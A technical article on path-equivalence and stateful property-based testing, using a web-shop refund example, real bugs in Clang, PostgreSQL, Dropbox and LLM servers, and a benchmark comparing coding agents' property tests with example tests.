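The model-based properties find faults quickly in large part because they check so much of the result. Two of Hughes's properties for merging trees are logically equivalent, but one looks up a single random key in the merged tree while the other compares all the entries. On the same fault, the first needed 50 tests on average and the second needed 8.4. This is another reason to choose a broad o.

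The experiment covers one small data structure with faults that Hughes planted, so the exact numbers won't apply to a shop, though the general pattern probably will. A path-equivalence relation resembles a model-based property, with the second route as the model. The programmer doesn't have to write a separate model, but the second route may contain the same mistakes as the first. When a model is likely to share the program's bugs, Hughes suggests metamorphic properties instead.

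### When the routes are meant to differ

Some differences between routes are correct. Suppose the shop's terms set a 5.00 fee when the customer cancels and no fee when the shop cancels. In the running example, the customer's route should then refund 25.00 and the nightly job 30.00. The programmer can write this difference into the relation by requiring the customer's refund to be exactly 5.00 less than the job's. The terms may not cover the case where only 3.00 is left to refund, and until the shop's owner decides what should happen, neither route is wrong. The programmer should record the decision where the next person (or agent) to change the code will find it.

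Specifying the expected result for an awkward case can detect more faults than excluding the case from the test. When Hughes inserted the same key twice with different values, the order mattered because the second value replaces the first. A version of his property that only covers different keys detected one of the eight faulty trees, while a version that also specifies what must happen when the keys are the same detected three.

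Whether a difference counts as a bug also depends on the specification. Naziri and colleagues count a disagreement between two implementations only if both specify the same behaviour. A tester's reasonable expectation is not enough. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tested popular Python packages and found that the `easter()` function in the date library dateutil sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendar systems, but agreed that it was confusing. The agent also expected the `LookupDict` class in the web library requests to behave like the standard Python dictionary it is based on. A maintainer had already said in 2022, in response to the same complaint, that it was never meant to.

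### Other pairs of routes

In the relation, a and b can also be sequences of operations or two ways of reading the same data, as they are in several useful relations.

| Kind | First route | Second route | What must match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single against batch | Cancel ten orders one by one | Cancel the ten in one bulk action | The refund on each order |
| Retry against once | Send a cancellation once | Send it again because the reply got lost | The total refunded |
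| Reordered operations | Change the address, then add a gift note | Add the gift note, then change the address | The stored order |
| Do and undo | Leave the basket alone | Add a mug and remove it | The basket's contents and total |
| Cached against fresh | Read the refund from a saved copy of the page | Read it from the database | The amount shown |
| Streamed against whole | Download the order list in pieces | Download it as one file | The complete text |

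The retry relation is o(run(a, run(a, s))) = o(run(a, s)). It is worth testing in any code that moves money, because programs resend requests when the network loses a reply.

These relations also depend on what the program is supposed to do. A partial refund followed by a cancellation is not equivalent to the same two steps reversed, because the shop should reject a refund on a cancelled order. Reinstating a cancelled order shouldn't erase the record of the cancellation, so a do-and-undo test has to leave the order's history out of o.

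Maaz and colleagues used a relation between a whole and its parts to find a fault in AWS Lambda Powertools, a library for Amazon's cloud service. One of its functions splits a dictionary into chunks. Putting the chunks back together should give the original dictionary, but the function kept returning the first chunk. An example test would have missed this if its dictionary fit in one chunk. MacIver's date test checks a do-and-undo relation, and it failed on five seconds past midnight on 1 January of the year 5. The dateutil library read this back as 1 May of the year 1, a mistake that happens only when the year and the seconds are the same number.

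Sometimes the relation comes from the software's manual. In the job scheduler cronie, a schedule that starts with `@weekly` must run at the same times as one that starts with `0 0 * * 0`, and Naziri and colleagues report tests of such equivalences. A relation may also require two results to differ. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested a function that should give different inputs different fingerprints but gave every list the same one.

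### Two disagreements in real software

Naziri and colleagues give two detailed examples, both from tests that an agent wrote. The first concerns a built-in function in Clang, a compiler for C and C++, that rounds a memory address down to a multiple of a given number. A program can call this function while it runs or, according to Clang's manual, use it in a constant expression, which the compiler evaluates during compilation. Both uses should give the same result.

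The agent's test generates small programs containing an array in which each byte holds its own index. Each program takes a pointer to one of these bytes, rounds it by both routes, and prints the new position and the value stored there. In the failing example, the array has two bytes, and the program must round a pointer at byte 1 down to a multiple of 2.

| When the rounding happens | New position | Value read there |
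| --- | --- | --- |
| While the program runs | 0 | 0 |
| While the compiler translates it | 0 | 1 |

The compiler had moved the pointer but still read the value at the old position. A test that compared only the positions would have passed.

The test also calculates the correct position with ordinary arithmetic and requires the running program to match it, so it fails if both routes round to the same wrong position. Its generator mostly keeps to cases the manual covers, for example by using only powers of two for the multiple. The generated program also hides the pointer's starting position from the compiler. Otherwise the compiler might compute the "run-time" result in advance, and the test could end up comparing one route with itself.

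The second example comes from the database server PostgreSQL, where the two routes are two functions. For each row of a table, a query can define a *window frame*, a range of rows around it. The function `nth_value(v, n)` returns the value in the nth row of the frame, while `array_agg(v)` returns all the frame's values as a list. The nth item in the list must therefore equal the result of `nth_value`. The agent's test asks for both in the same query, so they are certain to use the same data. It failed on this table, sorted by key:

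| Row | Sort key | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | empty |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | empty | 0 |

The frame in this query contains all the rows after the current one, except those with the same sort key. For row 1, this excludes row 2 and leaves only row 3. `array_agg` returns a list containing row 3's value, 0, but `nth_value(v, 1)` returns an empty result. `nth_value` is wrong, because the frame's definition includes row 3. The disagreement alone wouldn't show which function is at fault.

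*Add EXCLUDE TIES window frame test coverage* (Choi, 2026) noted that none of PostgreSQL's own example tests of `nth_value` used the option that excludes rows with the same key, and proposed one that did. But the new test would also have missed the flaw, because its frame includes the current row and the flaw appears only when the current row is outside the frame.

A second route can be as simple as a slightly rewritten query. Liu (2026), in *BUG #19533*, asked PostgreSQL for the rows where a count `c` was at most 1, and then for the rows where `c + 0` was at most 1. The first query returned row 1 and the second returned rows 1 and 3. Adding zero doesn't change the meaning, but it prevents the server from using a shortcut. The counts for the four rows were 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the shortcut stopped at the first 2, which is only correct if the count never falls again. Liu's third query computed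 the counts by a different method and also returned rows 1 and 3, so the first result was fairly clearly the wrong one. The developers committed a fix in July 2026, under Yan's *Wrong results from WindowAgg run-condition pushdown on count() with EXCLUDE CURRENT ROW* (2026).

### Answers that must not depend on other requests

Servers that run language models process several users' requests in batches to save time. A user would expect the same answer whoever else is in the batch. This is a path-equivalence relation between processing a request alone and processing it alongside others. The relation is especially useful here because a prompt has no single correct answer to compare the output with.

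The agent in Naziri and colleagues' study tested this relation on two such programs, vLLM and SGLang. It also checked that an answer is the same whether the server sends it in pieces or all at once. One bug report they cite describes vLLM on certain AMD hardware giving different outputs for the same request after it had handled others. Another describes SGLang losing some of a model's requests to use tools when the output arrived in two pieces.

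However, the batch relation doesn't hold by default, even at a "temperature" of zero, where a model always chooses the likeliest next token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang's output could still vary because batch size affects how the hardware splits up long sums, and computer arithmetic can give slightly different results when the grouping changes. In Python, for example, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A difference this small can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and the answers may diverge completely from there. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Thinking Machines Lab calls varying load, and therefore varying batch size, the main reason nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers.

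Developers can make the relation hold by replacing the operations responsible with "batch-invariant" versions, whose results don't depend on the size of the batch. vLLM-Ascend's *Batch Invariance* describes such a mode for a version of vLLM that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. The mode is in beta and off by default. When it is on, any difference between the two answers is a bug. Otherwise, a test needs a weaker comparison, such as whether the probabilities for the first token agree within a small tolerance. Some invariants must hold whether the mode is on or off, such as that one user's private text never appears in another user's answer, because rounding can change the choice of words but can't cause that kind of leak.

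## Generating the operations and inputs that expose a difference

A test of a path-equivalence relation can find a difference only in the states it reaches. The tests so far build each order directly from two numbers, the amount paid and the amount already refunded. They find the nightly job's fault because their author already suspected that earlier refunds were involved. If the routes disagreed only after a customer had used a voucher and then returned one of two items, no choice of the two numbers would reveal it. A stateful test generates the operations as well as the amounts, so it can reach combinations its author didn't think of.

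### Rules, preconditions and invariants

In Hypothesis, a stateful test is a class with one method, or *rule*, for each operation. According to Hypothesis' *Stateful tests*, the library's guide to the subject, one run goes roughly like this:

1. Hypothesis creates a new object of the class, whose `__init__` method sets up a fresh starting state.
2. It picks a rule whose *precondition* is true in the current state and draws values for the rule's arguments.
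3. The rule performs the operation on the program.
4. Hypothesis checks every invariant.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, by default up to 50 times, and then calls a `teardown` method to clean up.

The test below applies this to the shop. It keeps two copies of one order and performs every purchase and refund on both. Then it cancels the first copy on the website and the second by one of the other routes. The `observe` function from the previous section returns an order's status and total refund.

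```python
from hypothesis import strategies as st
from hypothesis.stateful import (
    RuleBasedStateMachine, invariant, precondition, rule)

CENTS = st.integers(1, 10_000)
OTHER = {"support": support.cancel, "job": nightly_job.cancel}

class CancelAlike(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.start()

    def start(self):
        self.a = Order(paid=0, refunded=0)
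        self.b = Order(paid=0, refunded=0)

    def left(self):
        if self.a.status == "cancelled":
            return 0
        return self.a.paid - self.a.refunded

    @rule(amount=CENTS)
    def buy(self, amount):
        if self.a.status == "cancelled":
            self.start()                    # a new order
        self.a.buy(amount)
        self.b.buy(amount)

    @precondition(lambda self: self.left() > 1)
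    @rule(amount=CENTS)
    def refund(self, amount):
        amount = min(amount, self.left() - 1)
        self.a.refund(amount)
        self.b.refund(amount)

    @precondition(lambda self: self.left() > 0)
    @rule(route=st.sampled_from(["support", "job"]))
    def cancel(self, route):
        website.cancel(self.a)
        OTHER[route](self.b)

    @invariant()
    def copies_agree(self):
        assert observe(self.a) == observe(self.b)

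    @invariant()
    def refunds_within_payment(self):
        assert self.a.refunded <= self.a.paid

TestCancelAlike = CancelAlike.TestCase
```

The first failing run might have dozens of steps and several orders. Hypothesis shrinks it by removing steps as well as lowering amounts, and reports the result as a short program, shown here without the calls to the invariants:

```
AssertionError: assert ('cancelled', 2) == ('cancelled', 3)

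state = CancelAlike()
state.buy(amount=2)
state.refund(amount=1)
state.cancel(route='job')
state.teardown()
```

The failing sequence is to buy something, refund part of it and let the job cancel the order, which leads to the same two-cent order as before. Every step is necessary, since the routes give the same result without the refund or if support staff cancel the order instead.

A shrunk failure can also mislead. An overpayment of one cent looks like a rounding error, but the same fault costs the shop 20.00 on the order in the first section. Articles on the Hypothesis website call this the "threshold problem", in which shrinking makes a bug seem less interesting than it is. They also describe "bug slippage", in which shrinking an example of one bug produces an example of another. Before dismissing a one-cent difference, a programmer should try the same three steps with a large refund.

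For a test this small, a plain `@given` test that draws a list of steps and replays it on two orders would do the same job as the state machine. The state machine is worth having when later steps depend on what earlier ones produced. If the shop identified orders by number, for example, a rule that drew a number between 1 and 10,000 would almost never pick an existing order, and most of its steps would test only the "order not found" message. Hypothesis's *bundles* avoid this by storing values from earlier steps for later steps to reuse.

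Preconditions also avoid wasted runs. A rule could call `assume()` instead, which abandons the current run if a condition is false. If each step had a 10% chance of failing its assumption, only 12% of runs would get through 20 steps. A precondition excludes the unsuitable rule before it is chosen, so the run continues with another rule. But a wrong precondition can hide a fault completely. For example, the test above would always pass if a precondition restricted `cancel` to orders without refunds.

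### Adding a model of the correct state

The two-copy test uses the website's route as its standard. A stateful test can use a simple model instead, as in the model-based properties from the previous section. Hughes, in *Testing the Hard Stuff and Staying Sane*, gives the example of a circular buffer, a fixed piece of memory that returns values in the order they arrived. The model is an ordinary list. For the operation `get`, the tester writes three short functions:

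- The precondition requires the list to have at least one element.
- The next-state function removes the first element from the list.
- The postcondition requires the real buffer to have returned that element.

After `put 1` and `put 2`, the model is [1, 2], so `get` must return 1 and leave [2]. The model avoids the arithmetic that makes a circular buffer easy to get wrong.

 

The Hypothesis guide has a similar example, which compares a database on disk with a Python dictionary that models it. Deleting the line that removes a value from the dictionary causes a failure that Hypothesis shrinks to five steps: create a key, create a value, save it, delete it and compare. The bug here is in the model, not the database.

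Testers can also check several implementations against the same model. Arts, Hughes and colleagues (2015) turned more than 3,000 pages of specifications for car software into QuickCheck models for Volvo and tested components from many suppliers against them. The generated tests exposed more than 200 issues.

### How likely a random run is to meet the fault

Hughes argues for generating tests because the number needed grows quickly when features are tested in combination. If each of a program's n features needs three or four tests, the total is proportional to n. Testing every pair of features takes a number proportional to n², and testing every triple takes a number proportional to n³. The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the shop allows six operations on an order: buy an item, refund part of the price, apply a voucher, change the address, add a gift note and ship an item. There are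 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences of five operations, without counting different choices of amount.

Fortunately, a test doesn't need to try them all, because a fault usually depends on only a few of the steps. If a random run meets the trigger with probability p, then n independent runs meet it at least once with probability

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to the 7,776 sequences, assuming that all are equally likely and that other steps may come between the ones that matter.

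| Steps the fault needs, in a fixed order | Sequences that contain them | Chance per run | Chance in 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,651 | 59.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1,526 | 19.6% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 276 | 3.5% | 97% |
| 4 | 26 | 0.33% | 28% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.013% | 1.3% |

Random generation easily finds a fault that needs two or three particular steps, but not one that needs five. Longer sequences help because they contain more of the possible combinations.

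A fault that depends on an exact amount can be much rarer. Suppose the job goes wrong only if the earlier refund was exactly the price of shipping, and the generator draws refunds from 2,000 equally likely amounts. The probability p that a run exposes the fault is then 1/2,000. A hundred runs find it about 5% of the time, and a thousand runs find it 39% of the time. As a rule of thumb, finding a fault 95% of the time takes about 3/p runs, which is about 6,000 here.

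A programmer who knows that shipping is a special amount can add one line to make the generator produce it in one run out of 20. With p at 1/20, 100 runs find the fault 99% of the time, and 59 runs are enough for 95%, about 5,900 fewer than without that line.

The formula is only a guide, because real libraries do not draw inputs independently. Hypothesis keeps track of the inputs it has tried, so a test that takes a whole number from 0 to 19 runs once for each number and then stops. This is certain to find a fault that affects just one of the numbers, whereas 20 independent draws would find it only 64% of the time. Hypothesis also favours edge cases such as zero and empty lists, so it is more likely to find a fault at one of those than the formula suggests.

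### How many runs to make, and where

Hypothesis' *Configuring test settings* gives the default as 100 runs. An article by MacIver (2016) gave 200, and *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents' property-based tests, still does. The difference matters for moderately rare faults. If each run has a 1/100 chance of exposing a fault, 100 runs find it 63% of the time and 200 runs find it 87% of the time.

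Hypothesis's `max_examples` setting counts only completed runs, so Hypothesis may call the test more times than the setting specifies. If a test accepts only even numbers and uses `assume()` to reject the others, Hypothesis calls it about 200 times to get 100 usable inputs. The option `--hypothesis-show-statistics` shows how many inputs were invalid, which is worth checking for any new generator.

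A project can define profiles with different numbers of runs, for example 10 while someone is editing the code and 1,000 overnight. Very complex programs may need far more. Hypothesis's developers report finding new bugs in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, after several million runs.

Elhage argues in *property testing like afl* that the checks run on every proposed change must not fail at random once the code has passed them and been merged. That is a reason not to rely on them to find rare faults, even though 60 rounds of 100 runs add up to 6,000. If each run has a 1/2,000 chance of exposing a fault, 20 rounds have a 63% chance of exposing it at least once. The fault is real, but the failure may appear on an unrelated change, such as a spelling correction, whose author will probably run the checks again and see them pass.

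Hypothesis's `derandomize` setting makes a test use the same inputs every time. This prevents surprise failures, but later runs try no new inputs. It makes sense to use fixed inputs for the checks on each change and to search for new ones separately. Any failure the search finds can then become an example test.

### Discarding inputs or constructing valid ones

The simplest generator draws values freely and discards the invalid ones. If a test draws a price and an earlier refund from the same range and requires the refund to be smaller, it discards about half of its inputs. For an order of five items, each with its own price and refund, only about one input in 32 is valid.

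Filtering also leaves mostly small orders, because one-item orders pass half the time and five-item orders about 3% of the time. If the routes give different results only for large orders, 100 test runs may include very few of them.

A generator can avoid this by constructing valid inputs, as in the first refund test. The `refund` rule above reduces an excessive refund to the largest one allowed.

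Constructed inputs include only what the author considered valid. Neither of these generators ever refunds an order in full before cancelling it, because both leave at least one cent. If the shop does allow full refunds, neither test can show whether the nightly job then pays the customer a second time. The `refund` rule is also weak because it reduces every excessive amount to the same limit, so a large share of its refunds leave exactly one cent.

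In *Etna*, Keles, Shi and colleagues measured how much the generator matters. Their platform gives each generator a series of tasks, each a program with one planted fault that violates a known property. To solve a task, the generator must expose the fault within 60 seconds in each of ten trials.

The programs in the Haskell experiments were two kinds of search tree and two small programming languages with type systems. The researchers wrote one set of generators by hand so that every input was valid. They compared these with a naive QuickCheck generator that a library derives from the data types.

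| | Handwritten, always valid | Derived from the types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | all 167 | 124 |
| Tasks not solved in every trial | 0 | 43 |

On the 124 tasks that both solved, the handwritten generators were significantly faster on 83 and needed significantly fewer valid inputs on 89. So besides avoiding wasted inputs, they produced valid inputs that were better at finding faults. The advantage was small where valid inputs were common, as with simple search trees, and large where validity depended on several conditions. The programs tested are very different from a web shop, but the validity of an order with vouchers, stock and shipping also depends on many conditions.

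Keles and colleagues also varied the size of search trees from 3 to 30 nodes and found that larger trees were clearly worse at exposing some faults, despite the common belief that larger inputs are better because they exercise more behaviour at once. One fault appeared only when two separately drawn keys were the same, which is ten times less likely with 30 nodes than with 3. They advise considering how a property's inputs relate to each other instead of drawing each one independently. In the shop, a test that separately draws an order to refund and an order to cancel will, on average, pick the same order once in 30 runs from a list of 30 orders, compared with once in three runs from a list of three.

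A generator can also skip the operations and construct a complicated state directly. This reaches unusual states quickly. *Ephyra* (2026) describes coding agents that write generators and tune them against a metric. In one experiment they produced SQLite database files from scratch, whereas testers have usually sent the database a series of commands. But a generator may construct a state that no real history could produce. For example, if a real refund also writes an entry in a payments table, an order created with `refunded=2000` lacks that entry, and a route that reads the table will appear to be wrong. Using the shop's own operations takes longer but avoids such false alarms.

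### Searching with coverage feedback

A coverage-guided search records which parts of the program each input executes, then varies the inputs that reached new code to try to reach more. HypoFuzz does this for existing Hypothesis tests, switching between them and giving more time to those where progress seems more likely. Its developers compare it with traditional fuzzers such as AFL, which also use coverage but add overhead and are designed for one test per processor core. They also compare it with raising the number of runs in Hypothesis, which is simpler but gives every test the same number of runs, whether or not it is still reaching new code.

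HypoFuzz suits the separate search described above. *Announcing HypoFuzz* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2021) presents it as a complement to local tests and the checks on each change. The tool saves failing inputs in a database, so a programmer with access to that database can see the failure just by running the ordinary test.

The benefit of coverage feedback depends on the generator. Khuong (2020) added it to Hypothesis and looked for Heartbleed, a well-known security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The generator already produced requests in the right format, and with feedback Hypothesis found the flaw 11.5% faster on average. Keles and colleagues similarly concluded that, for tests in the language OCaml, coverage guidance mostly adds overhead once someone has written a good generator.

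Guided search is more useful when valid inputs are rare and nobody has written a generator that produces them. In an *Etna* experiment on a security monitor, simple random generation almost never produced a valid input. Guided search solved about 30 tasks in at least one of ten trials, but it solved fewer than ten of those tasks in all ten. One guided search that finds no bug is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct.

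Like a coverage report, the feedback cannot reveal that the nightly job lacks the subtraction. The search would keep histories that contain a `refund` because that operation reaches new code. It would be no more likely to keep a refund followed by the nightly job than a refund followed by the website, so it has to reach the nightly job case through the random choice of steps.

### Fresh state, clocks and steps that overlap

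Every run needs to start from the same state, and the two copies of the order must not affect each other. If both copies draw on a stock list with one mug left, the first takes the mug and the second cannot, so the test reports a difference even though both routes are correct. Each copy needs its own stock, vouchers and customer account, which usually means two separate databases.

State left over from an earlier run causes failures that are hard to reproduce. If run 37 fails because run 36 did not remove an order, the same steps will pass when run alone. Hypothesis always reruns the final failing example to check for this. A programmer who sees such a "flaky" failure should suspect the setup first, although the program may also behave unpredictably.

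Time should be one of the generated inputs. If a job cancels only orders more than 30 days old, the test needs a rule that moves an artificial clock forward by a random number of days. With the real clock, orders created during the test would never be old enough to cancel. The rule should sometimes move the clock by less than a second or not at all, since some faults occur only when two changes have the same timestamp.

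The test above performs one step at a time, so it cannot find a fault that requires two steps to overlap. For example, if the customer and a member of staff simultaneously cancel the order of 50.00 that has already had a refund of 20.00, both routes may read that 30.00 is left before either records its refund. The shop then pays back 80.00 in total. To find this fault, a test has to start both cancellations in parallel and check that the refunds total 50.00, whichever cancellation finishes first.

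Hughes used tests of this kind on a problem at Klarna, a company that handles invoices for online shops. Its engineers had seen two unexplained errors about every other month for a year and suspected dets, the part of Erlang that stores records in files. *How I found five lurking race conditions in mnesia* describes how Hughes found five faults with 200 lines of QuickCheck code. In one shrunk failure, the test opens a table and inserts a record. One process then looks up a record and deletes another while a second process opens the table again, which produces one of the errors Klarna had seen. According to Hughes's slides *Qcheck in industry* (2013), the developers fixed each bug the day after they received the failing case. People had used dets heavily for more than 15 years, and Hughes says the faults survived because tests for such overlaps are hard to write, so people don't write them.

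### Random operations on Dropbox

*Mysteries of Dropbox* (Hughes, Pierce and colleagues, 2016) combines these choices to test Dropbox, Google Drive and ownCloud, three services that keep copies of a file identical on several computers. The tests used a single file, usually on three virtual machines. Each random step read, wrote or deleted the file on one machine, or paused for up to a second. Occasionally, and always at the end, the test waited for synchronisation to finish, after which every machine had to have the same version. If two machines had changed the file before receiving each other's changes, the service had to keep the losing version in a separate conflict file.

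The researchers could not see when a service uploaded or downloaded the file, so they often could not be sure what a read should return. Their test computed every state that the hidden transfers could have produced and failed only if no such state matched the results observed on the machines. The number of possible states almost never exceeded 1,000.

The first two failures were mistakes in the model. It expected a conflict when two machines independently wrote the same text, and it also expected one when one machine deleted a file while another changed it. Dropbox reported no conflict in either case, and in the second it kept the changed file. The researchers considered both choices sensible and corrected the model. After that, the tests found behaviour that was much harder to defend:

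| Service | Shrunk sequence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropbox | Create a file and delete it on the same machine | The file reappears and stays |
| Dropbox | Create a file on machine 2 and overwrite it on machine 1 | Machine 2 never receives the new version |
| ownCloud | Create a file on machine 1, then replace it on both machines independently | Machine 1's new version never reaches the others, and no conflict file appears |

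In the second case, another change on machine 2 would overwrite the version on machine 1, and the lost text would not appear in any conflict file.

All of these sequences are very short, but they need the right timing. Dropbox reproduced the problems and said it was developing fixes. It believed that no user had lost data this way, because the local edit had to occur within the same second as the remote change and leave the file the same size. The researchers found a similar cause in the source code of ownCloud, which detected changes by a file's length or its modification time. It recorded that time only to the nearest second, so two quick edits of the same length looked like one. Google Drive behaved as expected, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers spent most of their effort on Dropbox.

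The setup also exposed a fault. Each run used a new directory to keep it separate from the others, and the researchers deleted and recreated these directories in batches. ownCloud sometimes deleted the new directories too, so the setup never finished.

Because timing varied, a failing sequence did not fail every time. The researchers ran each random test three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. While shrinking, they ran each candidate 20 times. If a sequence fails in one run out of five, the detection formula gives a 49% chance of seeing a failure in three runs and a 99% chance in 20. Shrinking needs the higher chance because, if QuickCheck misses a failure, it keeps a step it could have removed, and somebody then has to work out why the step is there. A failure missed during the search is only one of many chances to find one. The extra runs made shrinking slow, at 10 to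 20 minutes for each failure.

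## What property tests find that example tests miss, and the reverse

Nobody in the Dropbox experiment spent the same effort writing example tests for the three services, so we can't tell how many of the faults such tests would have found. PBT-Bench makes this kind of comparison for coding agents. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, divided them into 100 problems, and gave the same agents every problem under two sets of instructions, one that led to example tests and one that led to property-based tests. On average the property-based tests found more bugs, but one model did significantly worse with them, and the largest gain may have had little to do with properties.

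### The same agents under two sets of instructions

In each problem, the agent gets a library with planted bugs, along with the library's documentation and existing tests, which all pass despite the bugs. The agent has to write tests that expose the bugs. The *open-ended prompt* asked for a test that fails on the current library and would pass after a fix. It didn't mention Hypothesis, and no agent installed it unprompted, so the agents wrote only example tests. The *property prompt* required Hypothesis in every test, suggested kinds of property to look for (such as round trips and comparisons with a simple model), and asked for at least five tests covering everything in the documentation.

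To score a test, Jing and colleagues run it on the library with all its planted bugs, then remove one bug and run it again. If the test fails the first time and passes the second, it has found that bug. They repeat this for every bug in the problem. A test with a wrong expected value gets no credit, because it fails both times. *Recall* is the share of planted bugs that an agent's tests find.

This scoring can undercount broad tests. Suppose a library has bugs A and B, and either one makes the same property test fail. Removing only one bug leaves the test failing because of the other, so the test gets credit for neither. The property prompt reduced this problem by asking for one property per test. Recall also doesn't count false alarms. An agent could write ten tests that fail on correct code without lowering its score, although a programmer would have to investigate all ten.

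| Model | Recall, example tests | Recall, property tests | All bugs in a problem found, example tests | All bugs in a problem found, property tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | 43.0% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | 11.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | 18.3% | 56.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | 44.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | 38.3% | 37.0% |
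| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 35.3% | 38.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | 14.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | 5.3% | 25.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 21.0% |

Average recall rose from 54.6% to 64.0% across eight models, excluding Opus 4.8, which Jing and colleagues added after the main experiment. The changes for GLM, Gemini and DeepSeek could be due to chance, but Grok's eight-point drop probably isn't, and the researchers have no firm explanation for it.

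With example tests, Sonnet 4.6 found at least one bug in 98.0% of the problems, compared with 92.7% with property tests. But it found every bug in the library in far more of the problems when it used property tests.

Newer models do somewhat better. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on the same problems with two methods of deriving properties, and it found 88% and 85% of the bugs. The study did not ask the model for example tests, so its results don't update the comparison between property tests and example tests.

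### Properties or thoroughness

Opus 4.8 more than doubled its recall under the property prompt, but it also wrote far more tests, 22 per problem on average. Under the open-ended prompt, it typically wrote two tests per problem and stopped after finding one bug, even though it was told there might be several. The two prompts therefore differ in how much testing they call for as well as in the kind.

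Jing and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a third prompt. It kept the instructions to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification, but dropped the advice on kinds of property and the target of five tests.

| Model | Open-ended prompt | Hypothesis and full coverage | Full property prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
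| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1% | 49.6% | 60.9% |

(These figures cover only the problems that a model attempted under all three prompts, so some differ slightly from those above.)

Opus 4.8 evidently didn't need to be taught what a property is. The researchers think the instruction to cover the specification was probably what helped it, but they can't be sure because the third prompt also required Hypothesis. No prompt asked for example tests covering the whole specification. Without that comparison, the 42-point gain doesn't measure how much better property tests are. Qwen and DeepSeek did benefit from the advice on kinds of property. DeepSeek scored low under the third prompt partly because malformed commands often left it without a test file.

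Some outside evidence suggests that coverage of the specification matters more than the form of the tests. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) gave a model an explicit list of the rules a program had to follow and asked it to write tests for them. On 30 faulty programs, a method that generated property-based tests did no better than tests written from the list. The model wrote a test for every rule that required an error when it had the list. Without the list, it wrote no tests of invalid inputs for any task, though many of the bugs were in how the programs handled those inputs.

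A prompt's wording can affect recall as much as the kind of test does. Jing and colleagues rewrote the open-ended prompt and the property prompt twice each and ran Sonnet 4.6 once on each new version. Its recall ranged from 65.0% to 78.7% with the open-ended versions and from 76.2% to 84.2% with the property versions. The ranges overlap, but the average is about eight points higher with the property versions, so Sonnet's advantage with property tests does not seem to depend on one particular wording.

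The property tests also cost more. Sonnet's three runs cost $308 with the open-ended prompt and $631 with the property prompt. Counting each run separately, the example tests found about 2.7 bugs per dollar and the property tests about 1.4. The roughly 85 additional finds cost about $3.80 each, which is still very little compared with the cost of a programmer's time.

### How each kind of test goes wrong

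Jing and colleagues also sampled 160 failures to find a bug under each prompt and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Example tests | Property tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test requires a wrong result | 59% | 21% |
| A few fixed inputs miss the bug | 32% | 0% |
| The test discards the inputs that trigger the bug | 0% | 31% |
| The generator's range misses the bug | 0% | 31% |
| Other causes | 9% | 17% |

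The agents' main difficulty with example tests was working out the correct result (the oracle problem), and they often got it wrong. They made this mistake less often with property tests, where their main difficulty was the inputs.

In one problem, a bug in html5lib appeared only when two values were the same. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a property that would have caught it, but added `assume(val1 != val2)`, so Hypothesis discarded every input that could have triggered the bug. A precondition that keeps refunded orders away from the nightly job has the same flaw. Agents may add such lines because duplicates and leftover refunds seem to complicate the test.

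A generator that draws from the wrong range can also miss bugs, even if it discards no inputs. DeepSeek V3.2 generated expiry times for stored items with `st.integers()`, which can draw any whole number. The bug appeared only around particular seconds, which that generator almost never draws.

The proportions are approximate because a program assigned the causes by fixed rules. It checked the test file for patterns, such as a call to `assume()`, and checked whether each test passed before and after the fix. A test that calls `assume()` could have missed the bug for another reason. The causes also vary by model. Discarded inputs accounted for 75% of GLM 5.1's failures with property tests and none of Gemini 3 Flash's. Wrong ranges accounted for half of Gemini 3 Flash's failures with property tests.

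Even a good generator can miss a rare case. In a problem on finite-field arithmetic, an agent's generator produced the right kind of polynomial, but only some random seeds gave one with the necessary structure within the 200 inputs allowed. That test might have succeeded with 1,000 inputs, but more inputs would not help the html5lib test, however many were added.

### What each kind adds to the other

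The two kinds of test fail for different reasons, so they should find partly different bugs. To check this, Jing and colleagues counted a bug as reliably found if an agent exposed it in at least two of three runs. Sonnet 4.6's property tests reliably found 317 of the 365 bugs, or 86.8%. Its example tests reliably found 30 bugs that its property tests did not, bringing the total to 347, or 95.1%.

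Some of this gain would come from any second attempt. When Shukla and colleagues combined the results of their two property methods, Opus 5's total rose from 321 bugs to 342 without any example tests. They did not require a bug to turn up in two runs out of three, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But in Jing and colleagues' data, Sonnet's property tests gained more from being combined with its own example tests than with any other model's property tests, which is fairly good evidence that changing the method helps.

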